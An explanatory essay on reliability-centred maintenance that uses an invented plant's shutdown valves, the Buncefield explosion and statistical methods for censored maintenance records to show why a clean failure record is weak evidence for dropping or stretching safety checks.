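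| Failure-finding test | The failure is hidden and the test reveals it | The failure rate, how often the plant needs the device, and the risk it accepts |
| Servicing and lubrication | The item uses up a consumable, or its design needs fresh lubricant | How fast the consumable or lubricant runs out |

The task must also be effective, meaning that it deals well enough with the consequences of failure. If only money is at stake, the task must cost less than letting the item fail. If failure would affect safety, Naval Air Systems Command requires the task to reduce the probability of failure to a level the organisation has already set, whatever the task costs. For protective equipment, the relevant probability is that of the device failing and then being needed in an emergency.

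Many existing checks would fail these tests. Suppose a technician inspects a machine once a month for a fault that goes from detectable to disastrous in three days. Even a perfect inspector would catch only about one such fault in ten. This inspection isn't applicable, and a company could make a strong case against it without counting past findings.

The next step depends on the consequence of the failure. If the failure only costs money, the company can let the machine run until it breaks. If the failure could kill someone, Naval Air Systems Command forbids this and requires other action, such as a redesign, a limit on how people operate the equipment, or a change in procedure. Moubray has the same rule. The WBDG decision tree is less strict. Its last box includes "accept the failure risk" alongside redesign and redundancy, even for a safety failure.

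The stricter rule makes more sense for a shutdown valve, because an engineer who proves that a safety check doesn't work has found an uncontrolled hazard. The company can drop the check, but it has to replace it with something better.

### Setting the interval

How often an item needs inspecting depends on its P-F interval, the time from when deterioration becomes detectable (the potential failure, P) to when the item can no longer do its job (the functional failure, F). Inspections have to be closer together than this, or an item could start to deteriorate and fail between two of them.

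How much closer depends on how good the inspection is. If an inspector spots the warning sign with probability θ, the chance of missing it once is 1 − θ, and the chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Naval Air Systems Command sets this equal to the acceptable probability of failure, A, which gives:

n = ln(A) ÷ ln(1 − θ)

inspection interval = P-F interval ÷ n

In Gary West's example on Reliabilityweb, twelve bolts hold a structure together out of the operator's sight, and if any four come apart, it may collapse and kill someone. The reviewers estimate a P-F interval of two years from when the first bolt starts to loosen. They expect an inspector to notice a loose bolt 90% of the time, and the owner will accept a probability of 0.00001. Each inspection therefore has a 0.1 chance of missing the bolt, and since 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, five inspections are needed within the two years, or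 one every 0.4 years.

A common rule of thumb is to inspect at half the P-F interval, which here would be once a year. That gives two chances to detect the fault, and the probability of missing it both times is 0.1² = 0.01, a thousand times the risk the owner accepts. West also calculated that raising the detection rate to 95%, or accepting ten times the risk, would lengthen the interval only to about six months.

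The formula is cautious in assuming that the bolts will loosen, but it may not be cautious enough in treating each inspection as an independent chance of finding a loose bolt. If a bracket blocks the view of one bolt, five inspections are no more likely to find it loose than one.

This calculation does not use past findings. Suppose inspectors have checked the bolts 25 times in ten years and never found a loose one, perhaps because the bolts loosen only once a century. When one does start to loosen, the structure still has only two years before it could collapse. If the company has used the clean record to justify inspecting every three years, and a bolt starts to loosen just after an inspection, the structure could collapse a year before the next one. Naval Air Systems Command states the general principle that the way a failure progresses once it begins, rather than its frequency, determines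 whether an inspection is appropriate.

The P-F interval, the time from detectable damage to failure, has to come from evidence about deterioration, such as laboratory tests, engineering analysis, or measurements of items in service. Similar items can deteriorate at different speeds. If the intervals for three of them are 650, 700 and 920 hours, an analyst concerned with safety should use the shortest, 650 hours.

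Old inspection records can help with this estimate, but only if the inspectors found something. Naval Air Systems Command gives a formula for the case where the P-F interval is longer than the current inspection interval:

P-F interval = current interval × ln(1 − E) ÷ ln(1 − θ)

E is the share of deteriorating items that inspections caught before failure. If yearly inspections with a 90% detection rate caught 99 out of 100 such items, E is 0.99 and the estimated P-F interval is two years. If inspectors found nothing and nothing failed, E is zero divided by zero, so the formula can't be used to estimate the interval. Records of how far the damage had progressed when someone found it are also useful, and a language model could help by extracting those measurements from old notes.

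When the consequences of a failure are purely economic, its frequency does matter, because a cheap failure that happens once a century may not be worth inspecting for. But the analyst needs to know how often the failure would happen without the inspection, and records made while inspections were taking place don't show that directly.

The interval for overhauls and replacements depends on the age at which items wear out. If a failure could kill someone, the interval has to end before any failures are expected, so a correct interval should produce a record without failures. Naval Air Systems Command warns that such a record "is not justification for increasing the removal interval", because removing items later reduces the safety margin.

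Failures can also mislead an analyst. EPRI describes 203 failures of one type of circuit breaker, at an average age of 7.3 years. But there were thousands of these breakers, most had not failed, and the mean time between failures was well over a hundred years. Servicing every breaker at seven years because of that average would often mean opening up one in good condition. A model that averages the ages in failure reports without counting the equipment that kept working would make this mistake on a large scale and recommend too much maintenance.

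The quarterly valve test is a failure-finding test, so its interval doesn't come from a P-F calculation. It could also serve as an inspection if the technicians recorded how long each valve took to close. A rise from 12 seconds to 20 and then 28 would warn them that a valve was approaching a 30-second limit, but they would miss the warning if they recorded only "passed".

### When maintenance causes the failure

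The strongest evidence for doing less maintenance is that it sometimes breaks equipment. During the Second World War, a research group under the biologist C. H. Waddington studied the maintenance of Royal Air Force bombers. *The Waddington Effect*, by Ignizio, plots the group's data on repairs against flying time since the last scheduled maintenance. Repairs increased after the maintenance, then settled to roughly six in every ten hours at about the time the next maintenance was due. Waddington concluded that inspection "tends to increase breakdowns" and was doing positive harm.

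The scheduled maintenance came every 50 flying hours. The group recommended a longer interval and less scheduled work, according to AOPA, the American pilots' association. *Sometimes less is better*, an editorial from STLE, a society of lubrication engineers, says that Nowlan and Heap later discovered the same effect independently.

This argument is good because it uses both ends of the plot. The jump in repairs just after maintenance suggests that the work did damage, but that alone might only call for more careful mechanics. A rise in repairs as the next inspection approached would have meant that the inspections were preventing something, but there was no such rise, so there was room for a longer interval. The plot couldn't show how much longer because it ended at the next maintenance.

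A language model could help a company draw the same plot from its own work orders by separating scheduled jobs from unscheduled repairs and identifying what broke. The plot would be much better evidence for dropping a check than a list of jobs that found nothing. This would work for pumps and compressors but show very little for the fifty valves, because a stuck valve is recorded on the day a test finds it, regardless of when it stuck.

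EPRI describes how maintenance can cause damage. New parts can fail early, and technicians make mistakes. The risk is highest in intrusive work on complex equipment with many parts and adjustments. Poor training, weak control of contractors and doing a job too often all add to it. Doing a job rarely also adds to the risk, presumably because people get out of practice, so longer intervals don't always reduce it.

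Nuclear plants have seen many problems of this general kind. The European Clearinghouse on Operational Experience Feedback analysed 921 maintenance-related events at nuclear plants from 2002 to 2013. Its researchers selected the events because they were related to maintenance, so the total does not measure how often maintenance does harm or how many failures it prevented over the same years.

Even a test that opens nothing up can cause wear. EPRI gives the example of a standby diesel engine, where oil drains from the cylinders while the engine sits idle, so a fast start wears them before enough oil returns. Some valves also wear each time they move against a large pressure difference. Testing such equipment less often may make it more reliable, and a review should count that in favour of a longer interval.

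To justify a cut on these grounds, a company has to show that the task causes more harm than it prevents for the particular failure mode and equipment. If the failure has safety consequences, it also has to show that the remaining protection is good enough. Often the sensible response is a less intrusive check, such as measuring vibration from outside the machine instead of taking it apart. For the fifty valves, the company would need evidence that the tests wear the valves or leave some of them unable to close, but the evidence it has is that the tests found six stuck valves.

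### What the proposal has to state

A full RCM analysis is slow, and WBDG notes that such analyses have historically made little use of performance records. Language models could help with both problems. Many companies already use faster, streamlined versions that drop low-value tasks based on old records and staff knowledge. WBDG warns that these can miss hidden failures, and recommends them only where a failure won't cause deaths or catastrophic damage. A model that starts from work orders and looks for checks to drop works in a very similar way, so the same limit should apply.

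For a safety check, the proposal has to name the failure mode that the check guards against, state the consequence, and explain why the check is not applicable or not effective. Here is how that would look for the valves:

| What the proposal must state | The fifty valves |
| --- | --- |
| Failure mode | The valve sticks open |
| Consequence | Hidden, with a risk to life: gas keeps flowing in an emergency |
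| Why the test is not applicable or not effective | No reason so far: the test reveals stuck valves and has done so six times |

The model proposed annual testing, which is less drastic than dropping the test but still requires evidence that a valve tested once a year is likely enough to work when needed. The model's reason, 2,000 tests with no coded failure, doesn't fill in any row of the table.

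Ten years without findings isn't enough to justify dropping a check, because the record could have several explanations. If the inspection can't detect the fault, the company needs a better inspection. If the failure can't occur on that equipment, the company should stop checking. If the failure is rare but develops quickly, as with the loosening bolts, the company should keep inspecting every five months.

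## Why do hidden failures need separate treatment?

A protective device that fails while idle leaves the plant unprotected for a time that depends mainly on how often the plant tests the device. An engineer can use a short formula to calculate how a longer test interval affects the risk, even when the work orders contain no sign of trouble.

### Which failures are hidden

The word "hidden" describes a failure mode, and one device can have both hidden and evident ones. If a relief valve, which opens to release excess pressure, sticks shut, the failure is hidden because nothing happens until the pressure climbs too high. Opening too early is an evident failure, because the operators will probably notice it.

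Hidden failures are common. *Failure-Finding Frequency for a Repairable System subject to Hidden Failures*, by Lienhardt, Hugues and colleagues, cites an estimate that up to 40% of the failure modes in a complex industrial system are hidden, and that up to a third of the tasks in a full maintenance programme are failure-finding tests. These are upper limits, but a company that wants to cut maintenance hours will come across many of these tests.

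Equipment that runs all day can also fail unnoticed. Efficient Plant's *Understanding Hidden Failures in RCM Analyses* (2003), by a maintenance manager at a Californian nuclear plant, describes components that run in parallel although one would be enough. If two pumps run this way without separate indicators, one can fail and the operators will see no change. A flow meter on each pump would make the failure evident.

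Gas detectors are a borderline case because many diagnose some of their own faults. A detector may raise an alarm when its circuit breaks but miss a clogged filter that keeps the gas out, because its electronics still work. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and found clogged filters and detectors frozen on one reading. They counted 59 dangerous failures of point gas detectors (which sample the air in one place) that the diagnostics had missed. The detector gave a low or wrong reading in 47 of these and was dead in the other 12.

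An analyst has to use separate failure rates for detector faults that raise an alarm and those that stay hidden. Faults that raise an alarm leave the plant exposed only until somebody repairs the detector, while hidden faults can last until the next test. Good self-diagnosis may therefore justify fewer tests, but only for the faults it can detect.

### Harm takes a failed device and a demand

A stuck shutdown valve can cause harm only when the plant needs it to close. Engineers call each time the plant needs the valve a "demand", and they call a demand that occurs while the valve is stuck a "multiple failure".

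Asking what happens if one component fails is misleading. For one of two parallel pumps, the answer is "nothing", which sounds like a reason to let the pump run until it breaks. Efficient Plant allows that policy only where operators would notice the failure and a single failure would have no significant consequences. When a language model reads "no effect on production" in a work order, that phrase describes the effect of one failure only.

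The analyst estimates how often a multiple failure will occur by multiplying the number of demands by the chance that the device is broken when a demand arrives. That chance is the device's unavailability, the fraction of time it would not work.

### From the test interval to the risk

Just after a valve passes a reliable test, the chance that it is stuck is zero. After a time t, the chance is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. This is very nearly λt when λt is small. The chance therefore reaches about λτ by the end of a test interval τ, and the next test brings it back to zero, so a plot of it against time has a sawtooth shape.

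The average height of a tooth is half its peak:

unavailability ≈ λ × τ ÷ 2

EPRI reaches the same result another way. The chance that the device fails during an interval is λτ, and a failed device has been broken for half the interval, on average, when the test finds it.

The six notes about stuck valves gave a rate of 0.012 failures per valve-year. The unavailability is 0.012 × 0.25 ÷ 2 = 0.0015 with quarterly tests and 0.012 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.006 with annual tests.

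Suppose also that each valve has one demand every ten years, or five a year across the plant. With quarterly tests, the expected number of unprotected demands is 5 × 0.0015 = 0.0075 a year, or one every 133 years. With annual tests, it is 5 × 0.006 = 0.03 a year, or one every 33 years. An unprotected demand won't necessarily cause a disaster, because another valve or an alert operator may stop the gas.

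The formula doesn't work if the plant stops testing, because an endless interval would give an unavailability above 1. For this case, Lienhardt and colleagues derive a long-run unavailability equal to the failure rate divided by the sum of the failure rate and the demand rate. For the valves, this is 0.012 ÷ (0.012 + 0.1), or about 0.107. The result assumes that the plant repairs a valve after an emergency reveals that it has failed.

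| | Quarterly tests | Annual tests | No tests, in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unavailability of each valve | 0.0015 | 0.006 | 0.107 |
| Average number of the 50 valves stuck at any moment | 0.075 | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| Unprotected demands per year | 0.0075 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Average time between them | 133 years | 33 years | Just under 2 years |

The formula rests on four assumptions:

- **The failure rate is constant.** If the valves corrode and fail more often as they age, an average from the past ten years will be too low for the next ten.
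- **The interval is short compared with the time between failures.** EPRI treats the approximation as close when λτ is below about 0.1, and for annual valve tests it is only 0.012.
- **The test is perfect.** It finds every failure and leaves the device working.
- **Repair is quick.** If a stuck valve stayed in service for a month after each discovery, that would add 0.012 ÷ 12 = 0.001 to the unavailability, though the operators would at least know about it and could take precautions.

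### Why failures per test is the wrong rate

A different calculation makes annual testing look much safer. Six failures in 2,000 tests is 0.003 failures per test. If that is the chance that a valve will fail each time the plant needs it, the chance doesn't depend on how often the plant tests the valve. Annual testing would then add no risk and would reduce the number of stuck valves from about six a decade to between one and two.

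Safety analysts use a model in which the demand itself causes a device to fail, and a language model could easily produce it from a count of tests and a count of failures. It suits some devices, such as missiles, but EPRI is sceptical of it for most standby equipment, because corrosion, dirt and ageing lubricant act over time. If the model were right, equipment could not fail while on standby, and tests would have no hidden failures to find.

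EPRI suggests choosing between the two models by imagining two identical devices that go through the same number of tests, one over one year and the other over three. If the second would probably fail more often, time matters, and the analyst should use a rate per year. In its own survey of electric motors, EPRI linked about three times as many causes of deterioration to time in standby as to the number of demands.

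### Choosing an interval

The formula also works in reverse. Once a company has decided how much unavailability it will accept, the longest test interval is:

τ = 2 × target unavailability ÷ λ

Suppose the owner of the fifty valves will accept one unprotected demand in 100 years, or 0.01 a year. With five demands a year, the target unavailability is 0.01 ÷ 5 = 0.002. The test interval is then 2 × 0.002 ÷ 0.012, or a third of a year. So this owner could test every four months instead of quarterly, which would save 50 tests a year. Annual tests would give three times the accepted risk.

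The test interval depends on whether the reliability target applies to the average or to the worst moment. Berneski's *Deriving Task Periodicities Within Reliability Centered Maintenance (RCM)* uses a formula from Nowlan and Heap that applies the target to the end of the interval, just before the next test. In its example, a switch fails once in 15,000 hours on average and needs a reliability of 95%. The formula gives an interval of 769 hours, or about a month. The switch's average reliability over that month would be about 97.5%.

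The valves need testing every two months if the target is 99.8% reliability at the end of the interval, but only every four months if 99.8% is the average over the interval. Either target is legitimate, but a reviewer cannot check the test interval unless the proposal specifies which one it uses.

### Failures with a shared cause

The calculation so far treats each valve separately. Many plants put two valves on the same line so that either can stop the gas. The second valve helps much less if one cause can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

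Hauge and colleagues reviewed 1,120 shutdown valves and found 279 dangerous failures that no automatic system had detected. Of these, 68 belonged to 12 common-cause events. In one event, badly designed hydraulic connections made 19 valves close too slowly. In another, 11 valves were of a type that opens when it loses power, although the plant needed them to close.

Hauge and colleagues suggest assuming that 12% of shutdown valve failures are common-cause failures, compared with 5% in an earlier industry handbook. Three estimation methods gave 10%, 16% and 24%, and the figure ranged from 5% to 40% across installations.

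Even the lower figures make a large difference. If two valves on a line fail independently, the average chance that both are stuck is (λτ)² ÷ 3, which is 3 in a million with quarterly tests. If 12% of failures disable both valves, shared causes add 0.12 × 0.0015, or 180 in a million. With annual tests, the shared-cause figure is 720 in a million. A proposal that relies on the second valve to justify a longer interval could therefore understate the risk many times over.

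Records often don't show that failures are connected. Hauge and colleagues found that many multiple failures had never been identified as such, partly because nobody had properly investigated the causes. A language model might help by grouping notes that describe the same fault on different valves, if the technicians wrote down enough detail.

One cause can also produce both the failure and the demand. The review includes three valves that failed in freezing weather. If the same cold snap cracked a pipe, the plant would need those valves when they were most likely to fail. Multiplying an average demand rate by an average unavailability would then underestimate the risk.

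### Tests that miss failures or prevent them

A valve can pass its test and still fail in an emergency. On one installation in the review, the emergency valves on the risers (the pipes that connect the platform to the seabed) closed normally when the line was under pressure. Oxidised gaskets and a faulty spring stopped them from closing at low pressure, which was one of the conditions in which they had to work. The review counted ten failures from this one cause.

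Suppose the invented valves have a similar weakness, which arises at a rate of 0.001 per valve-year and which the ordinary test can't reveal. After ten years, about 1% of the valves would have it. Averaged over the decade, this adds 0.005 to the unavailability:

| | Quarterly tests | Annual tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures the test can find | 0.0015 | 0.006 |
| Failures it can't find | 0.005 | 0.005 |
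| Total | 0.0065 | 0.011 |

In this case the plant might do better to replace some of its quarterly tests with an occasional test at low pressure. That would be a sound reason to run fewer routine tests, but the company could give it only if it knew what those tests were missing.

The definition of a pass matters too. Among shutdown valves not on risers, Hauge and colleagues counted 100 failures to close and 153 cases of closing too slowly. A technician who writes "closed OK" without timing the valve would miss slow closing, the more common problem. Tests can also overcount failures. At some sites, staff tested relief valves by listening for them to open, and in noisy areas they recorded a failure if they couldn't tell.

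The formula also treats the failure rate as unaffected by the tests. Some tests wear equipment out, as the previous section described, so cutting them could lower the rate. But a test can also keep a device working by moving parts that would otherwise seize. In the review, eight fire dampers, which close to stop fire spreading through air ducts, had apparently failed for lack of lubrication, and other dampers had stiff shafts.

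If the quarterly test helps keep the invented valves from sticking, the failure rate of 0.012 applies only to valves that move four times a year. Suppose the rate doubled to 0.024 when they moved once a year. Their unavailability would then be 0.012, and the plant could expect an unprotected demand about every 17 years. Testing a quarter as often would have multiplied the risk by eight. We can't rule this out from the existing records, because every valve in them was tested quarterly.

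### How fewer tests weaken the evidence

A plant can measure how long a broken pump was out of service, but not how long a valve was stuck, because nobody knows when it stuck. The formula implies that each valve would be unavailable for about 13 hours a year with quarterly tests and about 53 with annual ones, but those hours would not appear in a report of recorded downtime.

Real emergencies provide very little evidence about whether a longer test interval is safe. Over a three-year trial of annual testing, the plant could expect 0.09 unprotected demands. The chance of seeing none would be about 91%, compared with 98% under quarterly testing. A manager who saw none could conclude that the longer interval was safe.

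Tests are therefore almost the only source of evidence of hidden failures, although shutdowns can supply some. *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Hauge and Lundteigen, 2008) describes systems that automatically report which valves closed when a plant shut down. It also advises staff to record how each failure was discovered and to describe the failure in detail in the free-text field. With that information, a reader can tell a valve that failed a scheduled test from one that failed when the plant needed it.

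With fewer tests, the plant also finds out later that the failure rate has changed. Suppose a bad batch of grease jams five of the fifty valves, and the plant spreads its tests evenly over the year. With 200 tests a year, a technician would reach the first jammed valve after about two weeks on average. With 50 tests a year, it would take about nine weeks, and all five valves would stay jammed in the meantime.

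A botched or skipped test also does more damage when tests are rare. If a technician signs off a test without doing it, the valve goes unchecked for another three months on a quarterly schedule, or another year on an annual one.

### Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. A gauge sent the fuel level to the control room and set off alarms as the tank filled. An independent high-level switch was supposed to stop the flow if the level rose too far. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), written by investigators from two UK regulators, describes what happened.

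At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck. The supervisors relied on its alarms to control filling, and the alarms could not sound because the displayed level had stopped rising. The high-level switch was then needed, but it did not work. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the top of the tank, and shortly after 6:00 the vapour exploded. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but the investigators noted that the harm could have been worse if the explosion had not happened early on a Sunday, when the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet.

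The switch had failed because of how contractors tested it. A technician would raise a small lever, which set off the alarm circuit without any fuel reaching the switch. The lever then had to return to horizontal, where a padlock was meant to hold it, because the switch was disabled if the lever dropped any lower. The maintenance contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they had installed the switch without it. After the periodic tests, they left the lever unsecured, either in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

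More frequent tests of the same kind would not have solved the problem at Buncefield, because they would have shown that the alarm circuit worked and then left the switch exposed to the same fault. Bentley's *Calculating a Failure-Finding Interval for an RCM2 Analysis*, a software guide, includes a term for unavailability that testing itself causes. If one test in a thousand left a device disabled until the next test, this would add about 0.001 to the device's unavailability, however often it was tested. At Buncefield, where the switch was often inoperable, the figure must have been far higher.

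According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, maintenance tests indicated that the switch worked, while operating staff said it didn't. A model that read only the completed test orders would have missed the staff's evidence and had no reason to suspect the switch.

There had been more warning about the gauge, which had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes they called the contractor. The Competent Authority found that staff did not use the electronic defect log consistently, especially when they could clear a fault quickly, and that the operations manager did not know how often the gauge was sticking. The six stuck valves in the invented plant are missing from the failure codes for much the same reason.

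## Why is a clean record weak evidence that a check is unnecessary?

Staff at Buncefield did not log the gauge's faults consistently, but a maintenance record can show no failures even when everyone fills it in properly. The equipment may rarely fail, in which case the company can check it less often, or the maintenance may be preventing failures that will begin once the company cuts it back.

### Two explanations for the same work orders

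Suppose a site has twenty compressors. Every month, technicians measure the vibration of each main bearing and replace any bearing that exceeds a limit. Over ten years, or 200 compressor-years, they replace 16 bearings and no bearing fails.

The work orders would be the same, including their dates, whether the limit is well chosen or far too strict. If it is well chosen, all 16 bearings may have been weeks from failure, and without the monthly readings the site would have had about 16 failures, a rate of 0.08 per compressor-year. If it is far too strict, all 16 might have run for another ten years, and the readings only led the site to replace good bearings.

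Statisticians treat this as a problem of competing risks. Each bearing has a time at which it would fail and a time at which a technician would replace it, and the record contains only the earlier of the two. Replacing a bearing before it fails censors its failure time, which means nobody will learn when it would have failed. *Mathematical Models for Reliability Data* (Bunea, 2003) traces the theory to the 18th century, when Daniel Bernoulli tried to separate the risk of dying from smallpox from the risk of dying from other causes.

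Collecting more of the same records doesn't help. Lindqvist and Langseth (2004), in *Statistical Modelling and Inference for Component Failure Times Under Preventive Maintenance*, point out that even an infinite sample would not reveal how long items last without preventive maintenance, unless the analyst assumes something about how the time to failure is related to the time to preventive maintenance. A language model that read a million such work orders without a mistake would need the same kind of assumption.

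The most common assumption is that the two times are independent, meaning technicians replace bearings without regard to their condition. The failure rate is then the number of failures divided by the time in service, here 0 ÷ 200 = 0. Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, calls this assumption unreasonable for maintenance because crews usually know something about their equipment's condition and act on it before a failure.

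An analyst can also avoid the assumption and accept a range. *Analysis of Reliability Data Using Subsurvival Functions and Censoring Models* (2023) covers such bounding methods. In a simple version, the low end counts only the failures, and the high end also counts every early replacement as an imminent failure. For the bearings, the range is 0 to 0.08 per compressor-year. That is too wide to set an interval, but a reviewer can see from it how much depends on those 16 replacements.

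In *Machine Learning and Economic Models to Enable Risk-Informed Condition Based Maintenance*, Agarwal, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to pick out failure-related work orders for the cooling-water pumps at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. They then estimated the mean time between periods when a pump was unavailable and the mean time between significant events. The gap between two such figures can give a company some idea of how often its staff deal with a fault before it stops a pump.

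### How failures drop out of the record

The bearings never reached the failure count because technicians acted early. Other failures go unrecorded because nobody thinks of the work that fixes them as a repair. Suppose a technician who tests gas detectors wipes each filter before applying the test gas. In 20 of 400 tests, the filter is so clogged that no gas could have reached the sensor. All 20 detectors pass after the wipe, and the record contains 400 notes of "tested OK". If the company halves the number of tests, it also halves the number of wipes, so clogged filters stay in place for longer while the record looks as clean as before.

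Failure records can be lost when bad equipment is scrapped. Suppose a site buys 70 pressure transmitters, and ten of them come from a bad batch. Those ten fail 12 times in total over five years, and the site scraps them. It then moves to a new maintenance database and copies across only the equipment still in service. The remaining 60 transmitters have each run for ten years without a failure, so the database shows no failures in 600 transmitter-years. With the scrapped units included, there were 12 failures in 650 transmitter-years, or about 0.018 per transmitter per year.

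The clean figure is fair for the 60 transmitters that remain but wrong for the next one the site buys, and it leaves out the checks that found the bad batch. Lindqvist names a 1963 paper by Frank Proschan as one of the first to deal with such differences between units. When weak units fail and leave a group first, the group's failure rate falls over time, although no unit has improved. An analyst could easily and wrongly conclude that the equipment becomes more reliable with age and needs less attention.

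Records that begin late have a similar effect. Suppose a plant opened in 1990 with 100 identical hoses, and 30 of them burst in the first two years. The plant replaced those 30 with another model. Its electronic records start in 2005, so they contain 70 original hoses and no early failures. If the plant now installs a new set of the same hoses and skips the early inspections because the record is clean, it will probably have another round of bursts. In United Airlines' study, the most common pattern was a failure rate that started high and then leveled off. A record can also end too soon, since hoses that wear out after 25 years can go ten years without a failure.

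Sometimes the selection works in the opposite direction and makes checks look harmful, because engineers tend to inspect troublesome machines more often. Suppose a site has 10 pumps that handle abrasive slurry and 30 that handle clean water. It inspects the slurry pumps every month and the water pumps once a year. Each slurry pump fails 0.4 times a year on average, and each water pump fails 0.1 times. Software that compares inspection frequency with failures will find that the pumps inspected more often fail four times as often. But without the monthly inspections, the slurry pumps might have failed 0.8 times a year.

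Waddington's group largely avoided this trap, because it did not compare bombers that got a lot of maintenance with bombers that got little.

### Resnikoff's argument

The best-known statement of the problem is in the mathematician Howard Resnikoff's *Mathematical Aspects of Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, which describes United Airlines' maintenance programme mathematically. *Uncover the Mathematical Insight of Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a post on a maintenance forum, still recommends the book to people in the field.

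Resnikoff argued that the designers of a maintenance policy most want data on critical failures, the ones with serious consequences. But a company could collect enough of this data only by letting critical failures happen, which the policy is supposed to prevent. The better the policy works, the less of this data its designers will have.

Reliabilityweb's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance and Enterprise Asset Management Systems (EAM)* adds that the few critical failures don't build up into a useful sample, because a company will often redesign or replace the equipment after one, and the next failure happens to something different. It estimates that most companies start their reliability work with about 30% hard data and 70% knowledge and experience. This is one consultant's impression, but it suggests how much a model could miss if it reads only the database.

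The argument is strongest for failures that are too harmful for a company to let happen. A company can allow minor failures and learn from them. The argument is also weaker for hidden failures, because a failure-finding test can reveal one before it does harm. Reliabilityweb recommends such tests as a responsible way to learn the failure rate of a device that nobody has tested for years. In the invented plant, the quarterly tests produced six records of the kind that Resnikoff expected to be missing.

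### What models of dependent censoring can recover

Since the 1990s, statisticians have tried to recover the missing failure times by modelling how maintenance crews behave. Roger Cooke's random signs model assumes that an item gives some warning before it fails, and that the crew's chance of noticing doesn't depend on how long the item would have lasted. If these assumptions hold and the crew catches 70% of failing bearings, the 30% it misses are a random sample of all the bearings, so an analyst can estimate the distribution of lifetimes directly from the bearings that failed.

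Lindqvist, Langseth and Støve (2003) extended this into the repair-alert model in *Modeling of Dependence Between Critical Failure and Preventive Maintenance*. The model keeps Cooke's assumption and adds a function, G, for how the crew's alertness grows as an item ages. If an item would fail at age x and the crew catches it first, the chance that they have acted by age z is G(z) ÷ G(x).

In the simplest version, G(t) = t^β. The crew then steps in at an average age of β ÷ (β + 1) of the average lifetime, which is 50% if β is 1 and 80% if β is 4. Analysts can therefore use the model to estimate how long items last, what share of failures the crew prevents, and how much useful life is lost by acting early.

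Lindqvist and Langseth applied the model to a mechanical component in OREDA, a database of equipment failures on offshore installations. The data contained 12 critical failures, 29 cases where a crew dealt with a less serious fault first, and 37 periods that ended for other reasons. Assuming a constant failure rate, they estimated 0.018 critical failures per unit of time, with a 95% interval from 0.010 to 0.029. They also estimated that the crew prevented 62% of the failures.

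If the 29 early repairs had nothing to do with the component's condition, the rate would be 12 divided by the total of the listed times, 1,380 units, or 0.0087. This is about half the repair-alert estimate and below its 95% interval. An analyst who assumed independence would conclude that the component lasts about twice as long, and might well propose half as much maintenance.

The data can sometimes rule out the random signs assumption, but they can't confirm it. If the assumption holds, then at every age, the share of preventive repairs that have already happened must be larger than the share of failures that have. Data that follow this pattern may also fit other models.

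An airline's records for a set of 1950s aircraft radios had 218 confirmed failures and 107 unconfirmed ones, in which staff removed a radio that then worked at the maintenance centre. Lindqvist and Langseth found that the unconfirmed cases were consistent with staff removing radios that were about to fail. But a test by Lindqvist and colleagues did not reject the much simpler explanation that these removals were unrelated to any coming failure (the p-value was about 0.15). The airline could not tell from its 325 records whether the 107 removals had prevented failures or been unnecessary.

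These models also need some failures, because under random signs the failures that maintenance does not prevent are the sample. A spotless record therefore leaves nothing to analyse, and a nearly spotless one leaves very little. Bunea describes data on pressure relief valves at a Swedish nuclear station, with four events that the maintenance staff would have wanted to avoid and 248 others. A plot suggested that random signs could describe the data, but Bunea notes that nobody had shown that this or any other model fitted them. *Testing an "Exponential Delay Time model" against a "Random Sign Censoring model"* (2014) makes the broader criticism that researchers had done rather little statistical inference with models of this type.

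Neither model suits the fifty shutdown valves, because a stuck valve stays stuck until the next test. Lindqvist points to a separate group of models for alarms and similar equipment. These describe how a device moves through a series of states between tests, and what the technician does about the state they find. A valve's states might be "free", "stiff" and "stuck". To fit such a model, the plant would need to know which valves were stiff before anyone moved them.

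### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose now that nothing has censored the record and that every failure is in it. Chance alone still limits what a clean record can show. If items fail at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing no failures in T years of service is e^(−λT). The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a record this clean would turn up only one time in twenty:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 ÷ T

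For 500 valve-years without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3.0 ÷ 500 = 0.006 failures per valve per year. For a single valve with a clean ten-year record, the limit is 0.3, so the valve could still stick every three or four years.

If the analyst counts the six notes as failures, the estimated rate is 0.012 a year. The upper limit is the rate at which six or fewer failures would occur one time in twenty. At that rate, the expected number of failures is 11.8, so the upper limit is 11.8 ÷ 500, or about 0.024 a year.

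These limits make a large difference to the test interval. The owner in the previous section would accept an average unavailability of 0.002 for each valve. With the same formula, but with the upper limit in place of the best estimate, the intervals are:

| Failures counted in 500 valve-years | Best estimate per year | 95% upper limit per year | Longest test interval at the upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
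| 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 8 months |
| 6 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 2 months |

So annual testing would be too infrequent even if the model had been right that there were no failures. A cautious owner who counted the six failures would test slightly more often than the plant does now.

The upper limit accounts for luck but not for failures that were left out of the count. At the estimated rate of 0.012, a plant would have a 1 in 400 chance of seeing no failures in 500 valve-years. The upper limit calculated from the zero count that miscoding produced is half that rate.

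### Why pooling makes the limit look too tight

An analyst who finds the limit too loose may look for more data, and a language model makes it easy to gather records from similar-looking equipment. Suppose the plant has another 450 valves that operators open and close every day, and none of them has ever stuck. Together, the 500 valves have had six failures in 5,000 valve-years. The estimate drops to 0.0012 and the upper limit to 0.0024. On those figures, the plant could test its shutdown valves every 20 months.

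The calculation assumes that all 500 valves share one failure rate, so more data only tighten the limit on the group's average. That limit is of no use for the fifty valves that sit still for months, which are the only ones that stick and whose own limit is ten times higher.

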